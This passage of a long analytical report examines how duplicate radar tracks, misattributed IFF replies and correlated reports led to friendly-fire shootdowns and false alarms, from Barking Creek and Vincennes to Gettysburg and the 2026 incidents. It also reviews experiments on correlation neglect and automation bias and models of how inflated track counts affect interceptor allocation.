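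The missing Link 16 message was a second silence. If the same figures apply to it, a crew that trusted both systems would multiply 100 by 100 and treat the two silences as overwhelming evidence of a missile. If a single fault on the ship can stop both messages, the correct ratio is about 10, and the crew would be relying on false corroboration. The probabilities are invented, but the investigation found that Gettysburg's crew had an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

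#### Evidence the ship did not use

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly units, on a contact the group had labelled an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

The blue tracks are the closest thing in the public record to two tracks on one jet, but they may have been a single symbol that changed colour. Either way, someone in the group could see the correct identity at about the time Gettysburg was firing. Investigators concluded that watch teams across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

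People made the decision to fire, and the investigation called the captain's choice "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense reports that the investigation also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. This saves time in a missile attack, but it treats a superior's silence as consent, even if he is silent because he hasn't understood what is happening. Task & Purpose reports a finding that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. By Shukla's chronology, he had about 40 seconds after the first shot to do so.

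It is still unclear how much of the blame belongs to the software. The Navy's summary stresses training, with good reason, since Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies, which suggests that it did not regard the technical faults as minor. Better training would probably have made the crew doubt the "unknown" label, but it would not have made the system attach IFF replies to the right tracks.

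### USS Vincennes

An earlier Aegis cruiser had the opposite problem with IFF. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's formal inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had the ship's own recordings, which show that the airliner was climbing steadily and answering IFF with a civilian code. An operator on Vincennes also read a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. According to the inquiry, he had probably left the IFF equipment set to the area around the airport after the airliner had flown on, and picked up a military aircraft there.

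On Gettysburg, correct replies were not attached to the right tracks, while on Vincennes somebody attached another aircraft's reply to the airliner. Both association errors led to a correctly counted aircraft being given the wrong identity.

Vincennes also briefly had a real duplicate track. It gave the airliner track number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft on their shared data link as 4131. The system correctly merged the two tracks under 4131, which reduced ambiguity from 2 to 1. Another unit's track of a different aircraft then received the freed number, 4474.

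The aircraft that had been given number 4474 was reportedly a military one, far away and losing height, so anyone on Vincennes who then asked about 4474 would have heard about the wrong aircraft. Later analysts have used this to explain why several operators reported that the supposed fighter was descending and gaining speed. A naval expert told Texas Standard that the people at the display thought they were watching a descending F-14 on an attack run.

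The track-number theory is plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't account for the F-14 label, which came from the misread IFF code. The inquiry emphasized stress and what it called "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit new data to an attack one already expects. It also concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, which is compatible with the theory because reusing a free number was part of the design.

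Link 11, the older data link in use at the time, had to reuse some track numbers. Each number had four digits from 0 to 7, so all units shared 8⁴ = 4,096 numbers for the objects they reported. Link 16 has more than half a million, so a system can leave a dropped number unused for longer. Operators can still be confused if they remember the old number and the screen shows only the new one.

A second judgement was also available in 1988. Sides and Vincennes shared a data link and had the same, correct track, but the captain of Sides considered it no threat. Vincennes did not act on his better assessment before it fired.

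### Barking Creek

The error at Barking Creek increased the apparent number of attackers. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war on Germany, the RAF received a report of unidentified aircraft near the Essex coast and sent up Hurricane fighters. Controllers then saw apparent enemy raids on their plotting tables and sent up more squadrons, which appeared as more raids.

There was no German raid, but Spitfires from one of these squadrons attacked two Hurricanes flying behind their main formation and shot down both. Pilot Officer Montague Hulton-Harrop became the first RAF fighter pilot killed in the war.

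Histories of British radar usually trace the false raids to Chain Home, the network of fixed radars along the coast. Its antennas received echoes from behind as well as from in front, and operators needed an additional check to tell them apart. If that check failed, the station plotted an aircraft that was over land as if it were the same distance out to sea. A squadron 30 km west of the radar would appear 30 km east of it, 60 km from its true position. A gate designed for ordinary measurement error would not match the two positions to the same squadron.

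The controllers saw attackers where there were none. Under the SIAP measures, a plot out at sea could count as a duplicate of a British squadron's track or as spurious, depending on the assignment rule.

The feedback made the mistake convincing. Suppose the controllers sent up one squadron for each raid they saw. After the first false raid, the radar would plot the responding squadron as a second raid, and the controllers would send up another squadron. To someone at the table, the new raids would seem to confirm the first, although the response had created all of them. An automatic system that launched interceptors and then mistook them for new threats could do the same, much faster.

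The last check was visual identification by the Spitfire pilots, who expected Germans and attacked when they saw two aircraft trailing a formation. Few RAF aircraft carried IFF then, so neither the radar stations nor the pilots had a quick way to verify that an aircraft labelled "enemy" was hostile. A court martial acquitted the two pilots who had fired.

Participants and historians reconstructed much of this afterwards, and accounts differ on what the first report described. There is no recording of the plots comparable to the Vincennes tapes. The general mechanism is well supported, but nobody can say how many false raids came from how many British squadrons.

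### Two nuclear alarms

The United States and the Soviet Union each had a false warning of nuclear attack in which outside evidence gave officers a reason to doubt the sensors. Neither warning began with a duplicate track, but both are useful comparisons because the people involved had very little time to judge a high-confidence machine report and judged it correctly.

On 5 October 1960, a new US early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a large missile attack from the direction of the Soviet Union, reportedly with 99.9% certainty. The echoes came from the Moon, which was rising over Norway.

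A radar that sends repeated pulses normally times each echo from its latest pulse. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and a radar that sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds has sent about 64 more by then. The largest range this radar can show is 6,000 km, so it places the Moon, which is 384,000 km away, somewhere within that distance. The ghost that Postol proposed over Iraq would also result from timing a pulse from the wrong starting point, but the pulse would come from a second radar.

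Officers at the air-defence headquarters in Colorado had other reasons to hesitate. Most accounts mention that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack seem less likely. His presence was weak evidence, but it was independent of the radar, so no fault at Thule could have produced it. Another report from the same echoes would have carried a precise position and a high confidence but added no new evidence.

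The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The satellite-warning centre outside Moscow reported a missile launch in the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that caused the satellite's sensors to register the light as a rocket's flame.

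Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He knew that the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles from America would have needed several more minutes to come into their view. He also thought that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five.

Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that a detection had to pass nearly thirty computer checks. These checks used data from the satellite, so a reflection that looked enough like a launch could pass one after another. Passing them therefore did not settle whether a launch was real. Treating each check as separate confirmation would have been the same mistake as counting three copies of one report as three reports.

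Petrov doubted the missile warning in 1983 partly because it showed too few missiles for a first strike. Twenty years later, a count that was too high seems to have made the Patriot crew of Echo Battery equally suspicious. Operators could not safely rely on an implausible count as a general rule for spotting false alarms. If sunlight had produced two hundred detections in 1983, the number would have looked right for a first strike, and Petrov would have lost his best argument that the warning was false.

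The time available may explain the different outcomes better than judgement does. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, so Petrov could spend minutes on his decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, and Gettysburg fired within about two minutes of detecting the jets. But the crew of Vincennes had nearly seven minutes from the airliner's take-off and still misidentified it, and these cases are far too few to measure the effect of an additional minute.

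Petrov's version also deserves some caution, because he is the main source for what happened in the control room, he first spoke publicly years afterwards, and he said he had never been certain at the time. Another officer with the same evidence might have passed the warning on, and officers further up the chain might then have stopped it.

### Kuwait and the bird alerts of 2026

Less is known about the most serious recent case. JED's *From Iran to the Pacific, US Spectrum Gaps Are Coming Into Focus* (2026) reports that US Central Command acknowledged losing three F-15E fighters to friendly fire in the first days of the American campaign against Iran. The aircraft went down over Kuwait in early March.

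In its acknowledgement, Central Command confirmed the number of aircraft and that friendly forces shot them down, but it didn't give a cause. Commentators offered explanations within days, before an investigation could have compared radar recordings with the jets' own equipment. Either a counting error or one repeated identity error could explain three losses, so an investigator couldn't distinguish them by the number of aircraft hit. The investigator would need to know how many tracks each jet had, what identity each track carried, and whether the shooters shared one air picture.

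In September 2026 flocks of birds on radar were twice mistaken for drones, once in Poland and once in Lithuania, and nobody fired. The Polish news site Interia reports that on 6 September the authorities restricted air traffic between Lublin and Poland's eastern border and sent a military helicopter to the place where a radar had detected a suspicious object. On 13 September Vilnius airport suspended operations and a NATO fighter took off.

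General Tomasz Drewniak, a former inspector of the Polish Air Force, told Interia that a flock of birds resembles a drone in both speed and size. He said modern three-dimensional radars are fairly resistant to weather, but clouds with a strong electric charge or ice crystals can still cause trouble because they reflect radio waves differently. In his view, nobody can identify an object from radar with complete certainty, so armed forces use cameras or send a pilot to look before they decide to shoot, because they could otherwise fire a missile at a hundred storks.

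A hundred storks shown as one symbol are undercounted by a factor of a hundred, but that would not matter to an air-defence officer. The important error is in identifying the flock, because the flock exists and the radar measured it correctly. An analyst who counted only aircraft as real objects would instead score the flock as a spurious track. Comparing false-alarm figures from two countries therefore requires knowing whether both counted birds in the same way.

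Drewniak also warned that Russia could create such alarms on purpose with a balloon or a cheap drone. He said a small metal reflector can make the radar echo about five times stronger. A helicopter flight, a fighter sortie and a closed airport are expensive responses to a flock of birds, and an opponent could try to provoke them repeatedly. But he raised deception only as a possibility, and Interia gives no evidence that Russia had anything to do with the two September alarms, which fell in the migration season.

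### Which errors get investigated

Case reports overrepresent errors that do harm, because nobody investigates a duplicate that an operator simply deletes.

Suppose a hypothetical fleet's screens show 9,000 duplicate tracks and 1,000 wrong identities in a year. If one in 3,000 duplicates and one in 100 wrong identities lead to a serious accident, investigators will examine three duplicates and ten wrong identities. Duplicates would be 90% of the errors but only 23% of the case reports. A reader with only those 13 reports could not work out how many errors of each type occurred. The scarcity of duplicates in the table is therefore weak evidence of how common they are.

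The Gettysburg case exposed errors that had not led to a public inquiry. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem between IFF and the ship's other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting. Other crews had presumably worked with the same fault without shooting down a friendly jet, perhaps because their other equipment was working or because someone noticed the error in time. Nobody has published how often IFF replies on those ships were not matched to the right tracks.

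Which cases become well known also depends on luck. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea targeted an American MQ-9 drone by mistake, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. The crew had misidentified the drone and decided to fire, so only this second fault prevented a shootdown. The second Super Hornet in the Gettysburg incident escaped by one or two aircraft lengths, and its crew's experience is public mainly because the first jet was hit.

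Even thorough investigators start out knowing the bad outcome. The Gettysburg investigators knew that the two contacts were friendly, and could pick out the "multiple data points" that should have told the crew so. An account of one night can't show how strong those clues were, because that also depends on how often they appeared on real missiles. Air Force Times reports that Houthi forces had tried to engage Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. Comparing the contacts on those occasions would show whether an unknown track at 300 knots was usually a friend, a missile or something else.

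One of the few partial counts of alarms that ended without incident comes from missile warning. In 1980 Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported on false alerts in the American warning system over the previous 18 months. Besides several thousand routine alarms, they counted 147, or about eight a month, that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. Only a few of these are known outside specialist histories.

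For duplicate tracks, the equivalent would be a log of every track that operators merge or delete, plus a sample of recordings to catch duplicates they miss. Navies already keep similar records of faulty equipment, such as Gettysburg's record of about 11 IFF failures a day. The log would also have to record how busy each watch was, because operators on a quiet watch have more time to correct duplicates than operators under attack.

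## Experiments on people: how false and repeated signals affect judgement

No published experiment appears to have put duplicate tracks on an operator's screen and measured how they affect decisions. Armed forces may have unpublished results, since a training simulator could produce duplicates easily. The published evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on repeated reports, imperfect identification aids and false alarms, mostly with students, cadets and members of the public.

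The closest experiments concern workload and incomplete tracks. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) has participants label objects as hostile or non-hostile at task loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15, and estimates the rates of correct and false "hostile" labels at each load. However, labelling many real objects is a different task from labelling a few that each appear twice. *Human - Automation Collaboration in Occluded Trajectory Smoothing* (Rathje, 2010) covers people and software working together on partly hidden missile trajectories. This is closer to the problem of double counting, because a missile can end up with two track numbers when part of its path is hidden.

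A direct test could compare operators' responses to three screens: four aircraft with one track each, the same four with two tracks each, and eight aircraft with one track each. If operators responded to the second screen as they did to the third, they would be reacting to the number of symbols. The same response to the first and second screens would mean they were discounting the duplicates, while a weaker response to the second than to the first would mean the duplicates had made them doubt the real tracks too.

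### Repeated reports

Correlation neglect is the tendency to treat reports that share a source as if they were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, measured it in a laboratory in Bonn, mostly with students. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for closer answers.

Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Anyone who knows A's estimate can calculate the other three from the averages, so both groups had the same information.

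In one task the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because A's high estimate is part of every number. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The second group's median was nearly two-thirds of the way from the correct 7.75 to the 9.88 that full double counting would give.

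Averaging the four messages gives A a weight of 62.5% and the others 12.5% each, instead of equal weights of 25%. The result is about as accurate as averaging 2.3 independent estimates, although the participant has four.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 is full double counting. With 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.05 for independent messages and 0.68 for overlapping ones. Most people scored near 0 or 1, so they tended either to see the problem or to miss it entirely. The bias cost the group with overlapping messages almost half of average variable earnings.

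Further versions of the experiment tested what makes the bias better or worse:

| Version | What changed | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | four computers, overlapping messages | 0.68 |
| High stakes | payment for accuracy tripled | 0.65 |
| Low complexity | two computers, two messages | 0.00 |
| Many messages | the same two computers, four messages | 0.25 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to air defence. The extra messages contained no new information. They also made the arithmetic no harder, because one of the four messages was the correct answer. But they still increased the average score by 0.34. A network that relays the same two radar reports by several routes may have the same effect on an operator.

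Participants took longer to answer when the stakes were higher, but the bias remained. They did much better when some tasks used overlapping messages and others used independent ones, and the instructions told them to watch for the difference. This lowered the average bias score by 0.25, from 0.54. A hint to think carefully about how the messages were produced had a similar effect. Most people could therefore do the calculation but did not notice that they needed to.

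The experiment measured people's estimates, not their confidence. This limits the comparison with military operators, because three copies of a "missile" report all agree, so the danger is that the operator becomes too confident. People who mistake overlapping messages for independent ones would probably also be overconfident, but these results don't show that. But operators have a harder task, because they often don't know where a report came from, while the participants had a diagram of the sources and had passed a quiz on it.

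Some air-defence simulations give participants no chance to notice that several cues share a cause. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, participants rate each aircraft by five equally weighted cues, including its origin, altitude and IFF reply. Two or three threatening cues make it "uncertain", and four or five make it "hostile". Suppose an airliner has two threatening cues, and an association error attaches a nearby fighter's IFF reply and radio emissions to it. The airliner now has four, so a participant who follows the rule will call it hostile because of that one error.

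### Following an identification aid

A combat identification aid tells a soldier or operator whether a target is likely to be friendly. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes three Canadian experiments on how the reliability of such aids affects trust and use. People's trust did not necessarily match the aid's reliability, but it still guided how they used the aid. An aid can therefore become more or less reliable without a corresponding change in how much people rely on it.

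An unreliable aid can be worse than no aid. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that, according to earlier reviews, aids tend to help when they are more than about 70% reliable and tend to interfere when they are less reliable than that. This figure combines results from very different studies, and he cautions that it needs further testing before it is applied to target identification.

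*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. Its participants were about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They decided from pictures whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds.

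In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It was described either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of rounds with advice. They did so about three percentage points more often in harder rounds, and about two points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to follow an aid than none. However, these and the other factors in the analysis explained only about 2% of the variation in people's choices.

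The public also found the task very difficult. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser, so a change of answer in this experiment is only weak evidence of bias.

#### West Point cadets

In May 2025 researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey:

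| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all AI trials in the easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of the same AI trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
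| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason. But the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, so the most interested may be overrepresented.

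The figures for rejecting correct advice look much too high. The paper describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 AI trials in total. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

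About 258 of the 516 trials, or half, should have had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of these as rejections. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they were in practice, then in about 200 of the 229 the first answer already matched the advice. The cadets would then have changed their answer in about half of the trials where they disagreed with correct advice. This makes the paper's conclusion that both groups reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice doubtful. The paper's overall rates of changing answers are also inconsistent, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in its tables but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text.

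The description of the adviser affected cadets more than it affected the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, though, the advice was right half the time under either description, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to the advice's accuracy, which they could not have known. In service, relying on such labels would help if they were accurate, but it would make a crew especially vulnerable to a supplier's exaggerated claims.

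These experiments measure reliance on one machine, because no participant received the same advice from several apparently independent advisers. They therefore don't test the effect of the kind of false corroboration that preceded the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

### False alarms and later true ones

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a true one, which is often called the "cry wolf" effect. Ignoring alarms can be reasonable. Suppose missing a real missile does 20 times as much harm as a needless alert. A crew should then respond whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If one alarm in ten is real, they should respond to all of them. If faults add so many false alarms that only one in 50 is real, they do better to ignore any alarm that no other evidence supports, even though they will eventually miss a real missile.

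People can also discount alarms more than the record justifies. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier work in which a failure increased distrust even of a normally reliable system. But in a mine-detection experiment with one human and one automated adviser, the automated adviser's false-alarm rate did not affect trust in it. Participants whose automated adviser gave few false alarms trusted the human adviser more, which one wouldn't expect from a simple cry-wolf effect.

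PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that pilots' trust in one component can affect their trust in the whole system, but that experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. An air-defence operator would find it harder to tell reliable sensors from unreliable ones if the screen showed only fused tracks, because the operator could not see which sensor was causing the duplicates. One misaligned radar could then lead the operator to distrust every sensor in the network.

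Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review of automation bias, which found that people followed wrong advice significantly more often when an aid had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy had varied. Occasional visible errors may keep operators checking. This is a poor reason to tolerate duplicates, but a crew may handle a duplicate worse after a year without any than after seeing many in the same week.

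Duplicates also differ from ordinary false alarms because a real object is present. An operator who has deleted many duplicates won't necessarily doubt that an aircraft is there, but may learn to assume that the second of two symbols moving together is a copy. This habit usually saves time, but if two missiles arrive close together, as reportedly happened over Ukraine in 2025, the operator may delete a real one. An experiment could test for the habit by showing operators a series of duplicates followed by a real pair, but the usual measures of trust in an aid might not detect it.

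### More threat or more suspicion

Duplicate tracks could make an operator see a larger threat and act sooner, or suspect a fault and hold back. Either response can be reasonable, depending on how common large raids and faults are.

Suppose a fault fills the screen with 15 false missiles on one night in 500. In a war where the enemy fires 15 missiles at once on one night in 10,000, a screen showing 15 missiles is 20 times as likely to come from a fault as from a raid, so the chance of a raid is about 5%. If such raids come on one night in 20, the chance is about 96%. The first case fits the Patriot crew's refusal in 2003 to believe that 15 missiles were real.

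The experiments suggest other conditions that favour each response:

| Condition | More threat | More suspicion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the count | fits the expected attack | far too large or small | case reports only |
| Past performance of the system | consistently accurate | errors the crew has seen | review cited by Kahn and colleagues |
| Checking the picture | difficult, little time | easy | Horowitz and Kahn, small effect |
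| Routes by which a report arrives | many | few | Enke and Zimmermann |
| Background in AI | some | very little or a lot | Horowitz and Kahn, small effect |

The effects in different rows can conflict. A crew may have seen the system make many errors and still receive a plausible count by several routes. No experiment shows whether the past errors or the repeated count would affect the crew's judgement more.

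Duplicate tracks may rush operators even when they suspect the duplication. A crew with two minutes to assess four tracks has 30 seconds for each. With eight tracks it has 15 seconds, and it must spend some of that time deciding whether the track is a duplicate. Horowitz and Kahn's participants followed advice slightly more in the harder rounds, when they had less time and could see less detail. An operator who distrusts the count could therefore rely more on the computer's label for each track, because there is no time to check it.

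People can also distrust correct data. Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes shootdown as a case where people under stress rejected correct output from Aegis. General advice to trust the system less would not have helped that crew.

### Displays that might help

A display could list which radars contributed to each track, but this may not be enough. In Enke and Zimmermann's baseline experiment, participants had complete information about the sources and still scored 0.68. A list that an operator can open with a click would probably help less than the diagram those participants saw.

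The versions that worked either simplified the problem or drew attention to the overlap. A display could simplify the problem by replacing three matching reports with one line that reads "one source, received three times". It could draw attention to the overlap by marking tracks with shared sources differently from tracks with independent ones, so that the operator regularly sees both. Both designs need provenance data that current links often don't carry.

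Even a correct count of sources can mislead, as with the two Patriot batteries that agreed about the F/A-18 in 2003. The display would also have to show which sources are likely to make the same mistake.

People may learn to account for related signals better from experience than from labels. Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, studied how people spread money across investments whose returns tend to rise and fall together. In three experiments, participants who read the probabilities of joint outcomes ignored the connection, while those who drew repeated examples of those outcomes took it into account. The equivalent for air defence would be a simulator session in which crews see two similar radars repeatedly make the same mistake. However, the participants were not making decisions under attack, and Enke and Zimmermann found little learning in an experimental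 market even though traders saw the true value after every round.

Feedback may have helped so little there because double-counting can give the better answer by chance. In the example with estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, the true number was 10, so the double-counting answer of 9.88 was closer than the correct method's 7.75. A crew that believes three copies of a true report will also be right, and may conclude that its reasoning was sound.

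**Showing uncertainty.** The third experiment in Bryant's summary displayed the aid's reliability as a graphic that became more degraded as reliability fell. This increased sensitivity, which is the ability to tell targets apart, separate from a general readiness or reluctance to shoot. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when its own display included the reliability information than when that information was shown separately. This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed displays, but the summary gives no effect sizes, and the project studied soldiers identifying targets on land.

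A reliability display misleads users if the number it shows is wrong. The Air Force program described earlier would have shown a crisp 90% symbol despite its low accuracy. Double counting would also inflate the displayed confidence. Users who pay close attention to the display would then be misled the most.

**Showing a range for the count.** A screen showing twelve hostile symbols could also display "probably 8 to 11 aircraft". No published experiment appears to have tested this on air-defence operators. The range could come from past exercises. If ambiguity has varied between 1.1 and 1.5, twelve tracks correspond to 8 to 11 aircraft, ignoring spurious tracks and missed aircraft.

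That calculation fails in the most serious case. If a misaligned radar has duplicated every aircraft, the 12 tracks represent only six aircraft, which is outside the range. The software would need to estimate the range from the current picture, for instance from how many tracks move in close pairs. Testers would also have to find out which end of the range operators use. A crew protecting a city might prepare for 11 aircraft whatever the lower figure was, and showing the range would then have very little effect on what the crew did.

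### From students to crews

Enke and Zimmermann's participants had up to five minutes for each estimate in a quiet room, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. More time and calm should make it easier to notice a repeated report, so real crews could do worse than the students. But crews know their equipment, and one that has seen the same relay fault many times may recognize it immediately. The bias measured in Bonn is therefore a poor estimate of the bias in a command post, though there is little reason to think that crews are immune.

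The results weaken the common objection that people would be more careful if their lives depended on the answer. Tripling the payment made participants spend more time but did not reduce the bias. The average payment rose only from about €12 to €22, a much weaker incentive than a threat to life. But the bias came from failing to notice the overlap, and more effort doesn't necessarily fix that.

The cadets are closer to military users than the public is, but they are not air-defence operators. Each worked alone on a survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit. In a real command post, a superior may be asking the operator for a decision while other units report the same target. Kahn and colleagues recommend further experiments with sergeants, experienced officers and teams. The experiment also could not measure omissions, such as failing to act on a real threat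 because the aid gave no warning.

Training can make operators more cautious about an automated system or more trusting of it. Kahn and colleagues attribute the cadets' caution partly to an education that covers AI and its limits, whereas the Patriot crews' training before 2003 encouraged trust in the system. Results from West Point should therefore apply better to units with similar training than to the armed forces in general.

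Experiments with experienced personnel tend to be small. In *Leading the Convoy*, 126 undergraduates and 29 members of special operations forces chose a convoy route when a human and an automated aid disagreed. With groups of this size, the shares choosing the automated advice in a single decision would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The average ages were 19 and 38, so even a large difference might be due to age rather than military experience.

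In another experiment, 22 drone operators used a fictional target-identification aid with either high or low reliability. Reliability affected their trust less than the researchers had expected, and the results suggested that fatigue changed how trust affected their use of the aid. Most laboratory sessions are too short to reproduce the fatigue of the last hours of a night watch.

Newer studies include more military participants but increasingly examine other kinds of advice. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, recruited military analysts for a study of language models as decision aids. Such models could repeat information in another way, because a written summary of a fused picture can sound like a second opinion even though it uses the same tracks.

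Rare errors are the hardest condition to reproduce. In the aircraft-identification experiments, half of the advice was wrong. An aid that is right 99% of the time would make no mistakes in nine out of ten sessions of ten trials, so researchers would learn almost nothing about how people handle its errors. They make errors frequent to get enough data. But if people check less when an aid is consistently accurate, these experiments will underestimate automation bias among crews with a good system. In a realistic test, crews would work with the aid for weeks before the first duplicate appeared, and probably only an armed force with its own simulators could arrange that.

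## Models of automated response: what an inflated count does to weapons and warnings

A battery that fires two interceptors at every hostile track will fire four at a drone with two tracks. This wastes ammunition, and if the battery is short of interceptors, it may have none left for another drone.

### How a track becomes a target

The software first ranks the threats. It projects each hostile track forward, estimates which defended place the object could reach and how soon, and combines these estimates with the place's value to produce a score. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to scrutinize predictions more closely unless they rest on well-understood physical laws, as predictions of a ballistic missile's impact point do. By that standard, a drone that can turn at any moment is much harder to rank than a ballistic missile.

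The software then works out which launchers can reach each object in time and decides how many interceptors to send. A common aim is to minimize

expected damage = Σ Vⱼ(1 − p)^mⱼ

where Vⱼ is the value of what track j threatens, mⱼ is the number of interceptors sent at it, and p is each interceptor's chance of a hit. Each term should stand for one attacker. A duplicate adds a second term for the same attacker, so the software tries to prevent the same damage twice.

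Duplicates also affect launch scheduling, because launchers cannot fire everything at once. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) simulates two launch sites with one second between launches and at most two weapons per target. If one site followed these rules with four duplicates on its target list, it would make up to eight extra launches, which take eight seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 50 m/s covers 400 m and a ballistic missile at 1.5 km/s covers 12 km. The two-weapon limit wouldn't prevent the extra launches, because it applies to each entry on the target list, not each real object.

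An inflated count can also change how a unit fights. If an operator needs 15 seconds per track, a two-minute warning is enough to judge eight tracks by hand but not 12. If the unit switches to automatic engagement whenever its operators can't keep up, eight drones shown as 12 tracks will trigger the switch. The operators, who are the most likely to notice the duplicates, then no longer examine the tracks one by one.

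Alert levels tied to a track count have a similar weakness. If a command raises its alert level at ten hostile tracks and the picture averages 1.5 tracks per aircraft, seven aircraft are enough to trigger the change.

### Eight drones shown as twelve tracks

Suppose eight drones approach and four of them each have a duplicate track. The battery has 20 interceptors, each with an independent 0.7 chance of a hit, and fires two at each track until it runs out.

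With a correct picture, the battery fires 16 interceptors and has four left. Each drone has a 0.3² = 0.09 chance of surviving both shots, so on average 8 × 0.09 = 0.72 drones get through.

With 12 tracks, the 20 interceptors cover only ten. In the worst case, the two uncovered tracks belong to drones without duplicates. Four drones then face four interceptors each, two face two, and two face none:

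4 × 0.3⁴ + 2 × 0.3² + 2 × 1 ≈ 2.2

The battery fires four more interceptors than it would with the correct picture, yet three times as many drones get through. The third and fourth shots at a drone add little. At a hit chance of 0.7, the first interceptor sent at a drone destroys it 70% of the time. The second raises this by 21 percentage points, the third by about 6 and the fourth by about 2.

The worst case requires all four duplicated drones to have both their tracks among the first ten. If the firing order is random, this happens one time in 11, and an average of 1.16 drones get through. But the order may not be random. A clock error duplicates fast objects but not slow ones, and fast objects usually rank higher because they arrive sooner.

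A different firing rule, spreading interceptors as evenly as possible across the threats, avoids much of the damage. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that this rule minimizes the expected number of missed threats. The proof assumes identical threats and identical interceptors, all fired in a single salvo before any results are seen. Its main step shows that if one threat has at least two more interceptors than another, moving one interceptor from the first to the second always lowers that expected number.

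Hong also assumes that the number of threats is correct. But the even rule still works fairly well on the inflated picture, because every track gets one interceptor before any gets a second:

| Picture and firing rule | Interceptors fired | Drones getting through, random order | Drones getting through, worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tracks, two each | 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 8 tracks, all 20 spread evenly | 20 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
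| 12 tracks, two each until none are left | 20 | 1.16 | 2.21 |
| 12 tracks, all 20 spread evenly | 20 | 0.74 | 1.23 |

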